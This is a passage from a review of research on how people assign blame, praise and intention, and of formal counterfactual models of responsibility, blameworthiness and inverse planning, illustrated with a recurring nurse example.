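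These results support the order, but partly because asking in any other order would be strange. Nobody can sensibly ask what a nurse's reasons were before assuming that she did something. Andrew Monroe and Malle ran a less obvious test, in which people revised their blame as they learned new facts. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and said how much they blamed him. Then they learned either that he had a reason for doing it or that he could have prevented it. If he had a reason, it wasn't an accident, so they had to go back to the third question and switch to the other path. They revised their blame more slowly in these cases. Surprise doesn't seem to explain the delay, because the delay remained in a follow-up where most of the stories required a switch.

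Monroe and Malle also found, in four studies, that people lowered their blame as readily as they raised it. Their revised ratings were, on average, the same as those of a group that had received all the facts at once. These results suggest that if a nurse gives an overdose and colleagues learn only later that the vial was mislabelled, they will blame the nurse no more than if they had known from the start.

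### Whether people blame first

Mark Alicke has developed the most explicit version of the view that blame comes first. On his culpable control model, a bad outcome or an unpleasant character triggers an immediate negative reaction. This creates a desire to blame, which leads people to exaggerate how much the person caused, foresaw or intended the harm. In his best-known experiment, a man causes a car accident while speeding home. Some participants read that he wanted to hide a present for his parents, others that he wanted to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine judged him more responsible for causing the same accident.

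Malle and colleagues reply that participants may have imagined the drug owner driving faster and paying less attention, though they admit that nobody measured this. Two other experiments support their case better. In one, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for a burglar. People blamed him less if the dead man really was a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend, picking up some clothes for her. Alicke took this as a sign of bias. But if a desire to blame were responsible, the death of an innocent man should have raised blame above the level in a control group that learned nothing about the victim. In the studies that included such a group, it did not do so significantly, while the death of a burglar lowered blame.

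In the second experiment, by Janice Nadler and Mary-Hunter McDonnell, oxygen tanks explode in Sam Norton's shed and kill a teenager. People blamed Norton more if he was a football coach who illegally gave his players oxygen than if he sold medical equipment, and they blamed him least if he kept the tanks for his sick daughter. Malle and colleagues rightly observe that a desire to blame can't explain why a good reason lowers blame. But a more general bias could explain both results, since people may excuse those they like just as they condemn those they dislike.

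Monroe and Malle's finding that people revise blame equally in both directions is stronger evidence against Alicke, because someone who wanted to blame should resist excuses. But according to Kupfer, one of their later studies found that when strong political partisans in the United States learned that an offence was accidental or done for a good reason, they reduced their blame less for opponents than for members of their own side. So people do sometimes treat evidence in a biased way, at least when they judge someone from a rival group.

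Malle and colleagues argue that participants will search any detail in a short story for clues about the person's mind, so experimenters can hardly show that a detail is irrelevant. This defence also makes their model harder to refute. If disliking the driver leads people to think him careless, Alicke will call that bias while Malle will call it inference, and we can't tell from ratings of blame alone who is right.

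### Moral luck

Suppose two equally careful nurses make the same mistake with the same drug. One patient dies, and the other has a stronger heart and recovers. Many people would blame the first nurse more, even though the difference between the two is luck. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

Outcomes affect blame less than the philosophical debate might suggest. Malle and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier studies in which the average correlation between the severity of the outcome and blame was 0.17, so severity accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in blame. In some studies that varied both the agent's state of mind and the outcome, state of mind explained six times as much of the variation as outcome did.

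Part of the remaining effect arises because people infer an agent's state of mind from the outcome. In 2019 Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery showed some participants a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, and most of them blamed the two equally. When separate groups each read about one agent, the outcome did affect blame, because people who read about a severe harm thought the agent had been more negligent. An observer who knows only that a patient died may reasonably suspect carelessness, but one who sees both nurses can tell that they took the same care. Nadler similarly found that character affected blame when each participant read about only one person, but not when the same participants judged a good and a bad character together.

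Bad outcomes also tend to reveal that someone had a false belief. The homeowner who shoots the boyfriend was wrong about who was in the house, so people may ask whether he had good grounds for his belief. Young, Shaun Nichols and Rebecca Saxe used cases similar to Alicke's to compare agents who all had false beliefs, and found that people blamed the agents about equally whether or not the outcome was bad.

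Punishment depends more on luck than blame does. Kupfer reports that people in Kneer and Machery's experiments punished severe harms more harshly, even after allowing for perceived negligence. Many people would therefore expect a hospital to dismiss the first nurse and only warn the second, though they might blame both equally if they compared the two.

### Character and the blame of victims

On the path model, a person's character should matter only because it is evidence about her mind or what she could have prevented. If a nurse is usually careless, her colleagues will more readily assume that she didn't read the label. Murray, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, argue that character also affects blame directly. Their Two Channel Model combines the two effects, and they tested it in three preregistered studies with 662 participants in total. (Researchers preregister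 a study by publishing their design and analysis before they collect the data.)

In the first study, participants read that Jim had, either accidentally or intentionally, taken his roommate Bob's ice cream or spoiled a television show for him. They rated how much Bob should blame Jim, then learned that Jim had either a relevant vice, such as dishonesty, or the corresponding virtue. They could then revise their rating on a scale from −3 (less blame) to 3 (more blame). On average, they raised it by 1.76 for a vice and lowered it by 0.52 for a virtue. The change was about the same whether the harm was accidental or intentional, and participants' judgements of intentionality didn't explain the change.

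The second study compared relevant traits with irrelevant ones. Participants who learned that Jim was selfish or selfless changed their blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction. Those who learned that he was clean or unhygienic changed it by only 0.14, which was not significantly different from zero, although participants rated poor hygiene just as undesirable as the relevant vices. In the third study, Jim took the ice cream intentionally, and participants also rated how far this reflected the kind of person he was deep down. These ratings explained part of the effect of character on blame, whereas ratings of intentionality explained none of it. Most observers think an honest man who steals ice cream has acted out of character, so the good true self that people assume when they ascribe values seems to affect blame as well.

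These studies make it hard to maintain that character affects blame only through intentions. Character could still affect blame through some other state of mind that the researchers didn't hold constant. For example, an honest man who takes ice cream probably plans to replace it. Murray and colleagues also only tested small offences between roommates, because readers wouldn't believe that a kind man had murdered his roommate's cat as a one-off. Character may affect blame much less for a nurse who poisons a patient than for one who skips a check.

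Victims are a harder case for the model. Niemi and Young, in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, note that people quite often assign some blame to rape victims. A victim does not cause the rape, so on the most natural reading of the model, the questions should end at causation, with no blame. But a college dean told one student who reported a sexual assault that she was partly responsible because she had put herself in a compromising situation. The dean's answer treats her as a partial cause and assumes that she had an obligation to avoid the danger, and with those two assumptions the model does lead to blame.

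Niemi and Young asked people whether "he" or "she" was more likely to be the next word after "George raped Julie because". The vast majority chose "he", and those who chose "she" were more likely to report sexist attitudes. Niemi and Young suspect that ideology gives people a motive to blame the victim and distorts their answers about causation and obligation. Malle and colleagues had already acknowledged that some observers begin with fixed assumptions about a victim's part in causing a rape, so their model can describe how these people assign blame. But it can't show that the obligations they assume are reasonable. A machine that followed the model's steps and learned its obligations from people like the dean would blame victims too.

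### When people look past the mind

Most of these experiments took place in Western societies. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten communities, using stories in which, for example, someone takes another person's bag on purpose or by mistake. According to Kupfer, participants in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to states of mind than those in eight small-scale societies with dense kinship ties. But the importance of intent also varied from story to story within each society, and Barrett and Saxe note in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people everywhere judge some kinds of case by actions and outcomes alone.

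People can also understand intentions and still treat them as irrelevant. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they take intention into account for other offences, and they understand the difference between knowing and unknowing incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that Malagasy people are considering both whom to blame and the danger the act poses to society. Researchers whose questionnaire asked only how bad the incest was, or what should happen next, could easily mistake the second concern for indifference to intent.

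English law also sometimes holds people liable regardless of their state of mind. A learner driver must meet the standard of a qualified driver even if she is doing her best, and someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever she intended. Lawmakers have defended such rules by arguing that states of mind are hard to prove and that some people are well placed to prevent harm.

According to Kupfer, this variation arises because working out what someone was thinking takes effort and may give the wrong answer. People therefore do it when the benefits are likely to outweigh these drawbacks, for example when they want to keep a colleague or find out whom to trust. They rely more on outcomes when they are under threat, short of time or mainly interested in deterrence. This fits experiments in which people distracted by a second task could still tell that a harm was accidental but judged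 it more harshly than they otherwise would have.

Development follows a similar course. Three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harms equally. Children begin to consider intentions at four or five when they judge whether an act was naughty, but their views on punishment depend on outcomes until about seven. Kupfer thinks many young children understand the intention but care more about whether the person was careful. This explanation is plausible, though it is flexible enough to fit many patterns after the fact, and some of its predictions lack direct tests. For instance, few studies have checked whether people interpret a relative's state of mind more generously than a stranger's.

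### How praise differs

Losing control can reduce blame for a harm without reducing praise for a benefit, as David Pizarro, Eric Uhlmann and Peter Salovey found in 2003. In one of their stories, Jack smashes the window of a parked car, either deliberately or in uncontrollable anger. In another, he gives his only jacket to a homeless man on a freezing day, either deliberately or because sympathy overwhelms him. People blamed Jack less if he lost control of his anger, but they praised him about as much for the uncontrollable kindness as for the deliberate one.

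The researchers explained this with second-order desires, which Frankfurt had also used to explain the unwilling addict. People assume that Jack would rather not be a man who flies into a rage, but that he is glad to be someone who can be moved by sympathy. They therefore credit him for the kind impulse and partly excuse the violent one. On this explanation, people still consider Jack's mind when they praise him, but they care less about whether he was in control than about whether he would endorse what moved him.

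Kupfer reports from another study that intent affects praise less than it affects blame, but motive can matter a great deal. In experiments that George Newman and Daylian Cain published in 2014, a man volunteers at a homeless shelter to win the affection of a woman who works there. People thought him less moral than a man who helped out at a coffee shop with the same motive, even though volunteering at the shelter did some good. The chairman who knowingly helps the environment but cares only about profit gets little praise for much the same reason.

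Yochanan Bigman and Maya Tamir reported in 2016 that people also give more credit for a good deed, and more blame for a bad one, when it took more effort. One explanation is that effort is evidence of how much someone wanted the result, as in the naïve utility calculus. If a nurse sits with a frightened patient for two hours after her shift, her colleagues will probably think that she cares about him. But if they learn that she stayed because her supervisor was watching, her effort suggests only that she badly wants a promotion.

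Effort also affects blame in another way, since colleagues will blame the nurse less for misreading the label if she checked it twice. They don't usually require anything similar before praising her. They don't ask whether she had an obligation to be kind, except perhaps to give her extra credit if she had none.

### What blame and praise require

The second premise of the case for giving machines a folk theory is that people rely on ascriptions of valuing, agency and intention when they blame and praise. For blame, the claim about agency is the best supported. Even people who blame victims have to treat them as agents who helped cause the harm. Intention also has a large effect on blame in most of the experiments, but it is not necessary, since people blame a nurse who carelessly misreads a label. To judge her, they need to know what she believed, what she could have foreseen and what her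 job required, all of which the premise leaves out.

Valuing affects blame through a person's reasons, and probably also through what an offence seems to reveal about her true self. It matters even more for praise, because people want to know whether a kind nurse cared about her patient or about her promotion. A machine that recorded only whether an act was intentional could roughly estimate blame, but it would praise the nurse equally in either case.

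The word "inputs" also needs qualifying. People's hostility towards an opponent can affect how they interpret his excuses, and outcomes can lead them to infer carelessness that wasn't there. A care robot predicting how staff will judge a nurse's fatal error would have to allow for both effects. To judge the error fairly, it would do better to compare the nurse with others who made the same mistake and whose patients survived.

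## Formal definitions of intention, responsibility and blame

Before a machine can work out who intended something or deserves blame for it, someone has to define intention and blame precisely enough to compute with. Several computer scientists and psychologists have proposed definitions that rely on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

### Causes in a causal model

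In a structural causal model, equations determine the values of variables from one another and from background conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use the example of Suzy, who throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with a rock of his own and will throw it if she doesn't. The model has three variables, each of which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). Background conditions settle whether Suzy throws, and two equations settle the rest:

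BT = 1 − ST

BS = 1 if ST = 1 or BT = 1, and otherwise 0

Suzy throws, so ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. To find out what would have happened if she hadn't thrown, we set ST to 0 and solve the equations again. Billy now throws, and the bottle shatters anyway.

Under the simplest test of causation, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle, so by this test Suzy's throw was not a cause, which hardly anyone would accept. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl therefore let the test hold other variables fixed at their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern,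 2014) reviews a refinement that also considers which circumstances are normal, because normality affects what people call a cause.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Causation is all or nothing, but people often think that one cause is more responsible than another. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

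1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If Suzy and Billy both throw and their rocks hit together, Billy's throw would have to change before Suzy's made the difference, so k = 1 and each of them has a degree of 1/2.

Suppose that eleven people vote and a candidate wins 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any remaining supporter could change the result by switching too. So k = 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five opponents have a degree of 0. If the candidate wins 8–3, k = 2 and each supporter has a degree of 1/3.

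Chockler and Halpern admit that their degree of responsibility measures how close an act came to being critical. A supporter in a 100–99 election gets the same degree as the only voter in a 1–0 election, though she might well feel less responsible. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses, the formula gives both people the same degree of responsibility.

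Even so, the formula describes people's judgements of groups fairly well. A survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which players had to count triangles as a team. A modified version of the formula was better than a simple counterfactual test, or the size of a player's own error, at predicting how responsible participants held that player. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, by Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, models judgements of voters by combining the causal role of a vote with what it reveals about the person who cast it.

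Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what she believes before acting:

Degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

Here s is a situation she considers possible, including how the world works and the background conditions, and Pr(s) is the probability she gives it. The symbol Σ means we add up the results for all such situations. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle, nobody knows which, holds live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

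These definitions of responsibility and blame leave out the agent's intentions, and they consider what else the agent could have done only when testing for causation. Chockler and Halpern say that moral judgement must consider both, but that they did not intend their definitions to cover them.

### Counting the cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the act with its alternatives and take account of what the alternatives would have cost the agent. For an act a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, they first calculate how much likelier the act made the outcome:

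δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

They then reduce this difference if the alternative was costlier:

Degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The cost of an act, c, can include effort, danger or emotional strain. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses an agent. If the agent had several alternatives, her degree of blameworthiness is the highest that any of them gives. In one example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob acted, so δ = 1, but the cost of saving Tom brings Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

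The trolley problem can illustrate the calculation with invented figures. A trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. The lever works 90 percent of the time. Pulling it will burn her hand, which has a cost of 5, while doing nothing has a cost of 0. N is 20.

| What she does | Outcome | δ | Extra cost of the alternative | Degree of blameworthiness |
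|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lever alone | Five die | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 5 | 0.9 × 15/20 = 0.675 |
| Leaves it alone when pulling it would cost her the hand | Five die | 0.9 | 15 | 0.9 × 5/20 = 0.225 |
| Pulls it | One man dies | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | None | 0.9 |

The bystander who pulls the lever gets the highest degree of blameworthiness, although most people think she did the better thing. This happens because the formula assesses each outcome separately and doesn't weigh five deaths against one. A machine that ranked acts by this measure would therefore get the trolley problem wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that other people might call the bystander responsible for the man's death rather than blameworthy.

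Measuring blame by outcome has the advantage of separating deaths the agent could have made less likely from those he couldn't. In another of their cases, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth's probability of dying falls to 0.2. If he doesn't pull it, his blameworthiness is 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no downside for him, 0.8 for the sixth.

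Praise needs a different formula from blame. If Bob could have shot Tom but didn't, nobody praises him for Tom being alive. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, such as doing nothing, and assign more praise when the act requires a greater sacrifice from the agent. They assign no praise for a good outcome that the agent didn't intend, which agrees with how little credit people give the chairman who helps the environment while caring only about profit.

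### Intention as what the choice depended on

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that an agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. They count an act as intended if the agent had at least one alternative and none with a higher expected utility. To decide which outcomes she intended, they ask whether she would still have had reason to act if those outcomes had been settled in advance. She intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if O belongs to some set of outcomes O′ for which

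Σ Pr(s) × U(a in s) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) × U(a′ in s, with O′ fixed as a would have left it)

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same condition. U is the agent's utility for the way things turn out, and Pr(s) is again the probability she gives to situation s. The maximum is over the alternatives a′ in a "reference set", which the modeller chooses. In words, once the outcomes in O′ are guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good as the act.

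The definition uses a set of outcomes because people sometimes want two things at once. In one example, Louis plants a bomb under a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. If he wants both dead, he would plant it even if Rufus were certain to die anyway, because it would still kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing the deaths one at a time would therefore suggest that he intended neither. He would lack a reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were already certain, so he intends both. If he wants only Rufus dead, the certainty of Rufus's death would be enough to remove his reason, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

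In the trolley problem, suppose that each death has a utility of −1 and the slight effort of pulling the lever has a utility of −0.1. In the ordinary version, pulling the lever has a utility of −1.1 and leaving it alone has a utility of −5. In the loop version, the trolley stops only because it hits the man. The table shows the utility of leaving the lever alone once one outcome is fixed.

| Version | Outcome fixed | Utility of leaving the lever alone | Did she intend it? |
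|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five live | 0 | Yes |
| Side track | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop | The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| Loop | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, with no separate variable for the hit | The man dies | −1 | Yes |

The definition separates means from side effects, as the doctrine of double effect requires. But the last two rows describe the same event and give opposite answers. The bystander intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, but she intends his death if a single variable covers both. Defenders of the doctrine have the same difficulty with closely connected effects. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable if the bystander can't imagine hitting the man without killing him, so the answer depends on how she thinks about the situation.

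A person who intends to affect something may not intend what happens. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether he lives, but if he dies in surgery, she didn't intend his death. The definition therefore adds that the agent intends only the best result she considers possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that when this result is unlikely, as with a lottery win, people usually say the agent hopes for it.

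Which intentions a person has under the definition also depends on the alternatives in the reference set. In one case, a man can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He saves George. If the only alternative in the set is doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If the set also includes the morally better act of saving Tom and Jim, he intends to spare his shoes as well. Norms can therefore affect which intentions follow from the definition, as they affect what people call intentional, but only if someone has put the relevant alternative into the set.

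In 2024 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a related definition for artificial agents, including language models. They too ask whether an alternative would have been as good if the outcome had been guaranteed, but they compare policies, which are rules for choosing. They also use the definition to infer intentions from behaviour. An experimenter can guarantee the outcome by some other means and see whether the system stops pursuing it. This test is similar to the one for agency that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse, and it has the same weakness. A system that can't recognise that the outcome is guaranteed will keep behaving as before, whatever it intended.

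### Comparing the definitions with people's judgements

An observer doesn't usually know an agent's utilities, so the model in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) infers them along with the agent's intention. It represents the agent's decision as an influence diagram, a network that shows how her choices affect events and how those events affect her utility. In the model, she intends the smallest set of outcomes whose removal from the diagram would change her best plan. To infer her utilities, the model starts with assumptions about what people generally want, for example that few of them want strangers dead, and updates these by Bayes' rule based on what the agent did.

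Because the model evaluates whole plans, it can explain a first step that looks terrible. In one case, the agent diverts a trolley away from one person and towards five, but a second switch can then send it down an empty track. The model infers that she intends to use the second switch and save all six.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model against the judgments of 100 people, who read about a man called Hank diverting a trolley. In the 11 versions of the story, each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether his act was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order to save those on the main track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. A version with three adjustable parameters instead of five reached 0.95. In the full model,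 the inferred intention to harm had 80 percent of the weight in judging permissibility, and the balance of lives had 20 percent.

The model fits the judgements closely, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adjusted it to fit them, and all 11 combinations used the same simple side track. They compared the loop case only with the general finding that people think it less permissible. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people combine intentions with numbers of lives than it is for the exact definition of intention.

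*A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2023) adds a measure of whether the agent made a difference. Participants watched animations of two characters on a grid. Red has ten steps to reach a star, and Blue can push or pull boxes to help or hinder Red. The model infers Blue's intention by finding which goal would make Blue's moves sensible. It then removes Blue and simulates Red's attempt 1,000 times to estimate whether Red would have succeeded alone. Blue's responsibility is a weighted sum of the two results.

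In each of two experiments, 200 participants in four groups watched 24 animations, and each group answered a different kind of question. The correlations with average judgements of Blue's responsibility were:

| Basis of the prediction | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made and intention | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Intention only | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Difference made only | 0.82 | 0.81 |
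| Visible features, such as the number of steps | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Wu and colleagues calculated these figures from other participants' ratings of Blue's intention and of what would have happened without Blue. The figures therefore show that people's judgements of responsibility fit their judgements of intention and the counterfactual, but not that the program can judge responsibility from the animation. The program's own estimates of intention and the counterfactual matched people's very well in the first experiment (0.97 and 0.95), but less well in the second (0.72 and 0.80), where Red tried to anticipate Blue and Blue could mislead Red.

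*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, a later and fuller paper by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, again found that the combination predicted average judgements best, with correlations of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.98 in three experiments. But in the second experiment, the combined model best described the judgements of only 14 of the 50 individual participants, while a single ingredient best described those of each of the others.

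### Overdetermined harm, negligence and wilful ignorance

Suppose two nurses each give a patient a full dose of morphine, and either dose alone would have harmed him. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, each nurse has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the harm. Courts don't always divide responsibility this way. Chockler and Halpern note that American law may let a victim recover all the damages from one wrongdoer if the other can't pay.

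Blameworthiness gives a stranger result, because it depends on what others were likely to do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a story in which Jones poisons Smith, not knowing that Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If we use a probability of 1 that Black would have succeeded, Jones made no difference to whether Smith died, so his blameworthiness is 0 even though he intended to kill. They find this reasonable and point out that in real life nobody could be so certain. The same problem arises when many fishermen empty the sea, since the rest would have emptied it without any one of them. Their degrees of blame may therefore add up to much less than 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, but leave open how to divide that blameworthiness among them.

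People judge responsibility partly by whether someone made a difference to the outcome. Wu and Gerstenberg (2023), in *If not me, then who?*, found that participants held a person more responsible when that person would have been harder to replace. But people don't completely excuse someone who made no difference. In one of the study's animations, Blue pushes a box into Red's way even though another box already blocks the star. Participants thought Red would have failed anyway, but they still held Blue very responsible because it was trying to hinder Red. A machine would therefore do better to consider intention separately than to treat a blameworthiness of 0 as innocence.

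Negligence is easier to represent, provided that someone supplies the right probabilities. A nurse who misreads a label is sure that the dose is safe, so her blameworthiness is 0 if it is calculated from her own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a lazy doctor never read the warnings about a drug that killed his patient. They recommend using the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. The third experiment of Wu and colleagues suggests that people also take into account what someone should have known. In it, Red met the same Blue twice and failed the second time. Participants who had seen the first meeting, and so knew what Red should have learned from it, rated Red's responsibility at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 44 among those who hadn't.

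The formula can't determine what a person should have known, so the modeller has to answer the path model's questions about obligation and capacity before choosing the probabilities.

People are wilfully ignorant when they avoid finding something out so that they won't have to act on it. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a patient is allergic to a drug. She gives it to him without opening his chart, which would have shown that he is. Her blameworthiness is 0.3 when calculated from her own beliefs, assuming that opening the chart would have had no downside for her. It is 1 when calculated from what she would have known if she had opened it.

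The definition of intention can distinguish wilful ignorance from laziness. Suppose a nurse leaves a chart closed and so does not learn what it says. Now imagine that the chart were blank, so that she would learn nothing by opening it. If she was lazy, she would still leave it closed to save effort. If she was avoiding the truth, she would no longer have a reason to leave it closed, so by this definition she intended to stay ignorant.

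The formula for blame does not account for this difference and can even reverse it. If the nurse did not open the chart because finding an allergy would have meant a long call to the doctor, a modeller could count the call as a burden of looking. The formula would then reduce her blame, although most people would hold that motive against her.

### What someone has to supply

In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) writes that to simulate a counterfactual, people need a mental model of the world, the ability to change something in it, and the ability to work out what follows. A program that has a model can change it and work out the consequences. It also needs probabilities and utilities, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that real agents don't have complete sets of either. The calculations can also become intractable in large models, though they expect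 most real cases to involve only a few relevant outcomes.

With these inputs, the definitions capture several distinctions that people make, such as those between causing a harm and being to blame for it, and between a means and a side effect. By these definitions, the chairman did not intend to harm the environment, because he would have started the program even if the harm were certain to happen anyway. Most people agree that he did not intend the harm, but they also say he harmed the environment intentionally, and the definitions have no separate account of "intentionally".

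These definitions also reduce everything a person cares about to one utility function. Like a single preference ordering, that function misdescribes the nurse who steals opioids unless someone builds her rejection of the craving into the model. The 2018 definition also doesn't represent commitment. It derives a person's intentions from her utilities at the moment of choice, so it can't explain why a nurse who has decided to go to her daughter's concert stops considering the overtime.

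Some inputs are moral judgements expressed as numbers. The modeller decides what counts as a cost, how large N is and which alternatives belong in the reference set. If a hospital assigns no cost to fully checking the label, but the nurses' union counts it as a real burden at the end of a double shift, they will calculate different degrees of blame for the same overdose with the same formula.

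## Predicting what agents will do

An observer who judges a nurse's error infers what she believed and wanted from what she did. The same folk theory lets the observer predict what she will do from her beliefs and desires. If she wants to give a patient his evening dose and believes that the drug is in the cabinet, she will probably walk to the cabinet, even if a colleague moved the drug an hour ago, because she acts on what she believes. Values and norms also help the observer predict her actions. A nurse who values her patients' comfort is likely to bring the dose on time, and the ward's rules make it likely that she will check the chart first.

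Observers seldom know someone's beliefs and aims in advance, so they usually infer what she is trying to do from what she has done so far, then use that to predict what she will do next.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give a mathematical account of both steps. Planning starts from a goal and finds actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts from the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible. Many goals could explain the same few steps, so the observer also needs some idea of which goals are likely. Bayes' rule combines the two:

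P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal she considers, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. All these probabilities also depend on the surroundings, such as where the walls are.

To calculate P(actions | goal), Baker and colleagues assume that better actions are more probable:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

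The value of an action is the negative of the cost of reaching the goal that way. If β is 0, the person moves at random, and if β is very large, she almost always takes the lowest-cost route. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues use the same kind of rule in the naïve utility calculus.

Suppose a nurse leaves her station, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to be going to the drug cabinet or the linen cupboard. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is 0.5.

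| | Drug cabinet | Linen cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Steps if she turns left | 4 | 8 |
| Steps if she turns right | 6 | 4 |
| Chance that she turns left if this is her goal | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Probability of this goal once she has turned left | 0.86 | 0.14 |

She turns left. That would be a long way round to the linen cupboard, so the probability that she is going to the cabinet rises from 50 to 86 percent.

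To predict what she will do next, the observer averages over the possible goals:

P(next action) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions so far)

Suppose a doctor calls the nurse away before she arrives, and the nurse later returns by the lift on the same errand. From the lift, the cabinet is 3 steps away through the east door and 7 through the west, while the cupboard is 6 steps away through the east door and 4 through the west. She will choose the east door with a probability of 0.88 if she wants the cabinet and 0.27 if she wants the cupboard. Before seeing her turn left, the observer would have put the chance of the east door at 57 percent. After seeing it, the observer puts the chance at 0.86 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.27, or about 80 percent.

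The observer can make this prediction without having seen anyone come from the lift. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) had already stressed this advantage in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. A program that estimates how people act from records of their past behaviour may need many records, and it has none for a new situation. Inverse planning replaces the records with the assumption that people act fairly efficiently.

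### How closely the model matches people

In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 participants watched "aliens" move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked places each alien was heading for. Participants considered the routes an alien could have taken but didn't. If it walked around a wall with a gap in it, they thought it less likely to be heading for a place it could have reached faster through the gap.

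In their third experiment, which tested prediction directly, Baker and colleagues showed 23 participants up to four paths that one alien had taken to its goal. They then asked whether, from a new starting point, it would take a direct path or one that passed through a particular spot on the way. Similarly, someone who notices that a woman passes the same shop on her way home, whether she sets out from her office or from the doctor's, will expect her to pass it again. Participants' predictions correlated at 0.96 with those of a model that allowed for one stop on the way, and at −0.03 with those of a model that allowed only a final goal.

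Baker and colleagues also tested the simple rule that an agent is heading for whatever it last moved towards. In the first experiment, it matched people's judgements almost as well as the best inverse planning model (0.96 against 0.97). When they extended the rule to predict paths from a new starting point, its score was only 0.54. A robot could therefore often guess where a nurse is going from her last few steps, but it would need more than that to predict her route on another day.

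These models left out the aliens' beliefs and assumed that the aliens could see the whole maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs. In its story, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and thought he would find that truck behind the building, although it never appears in the story.

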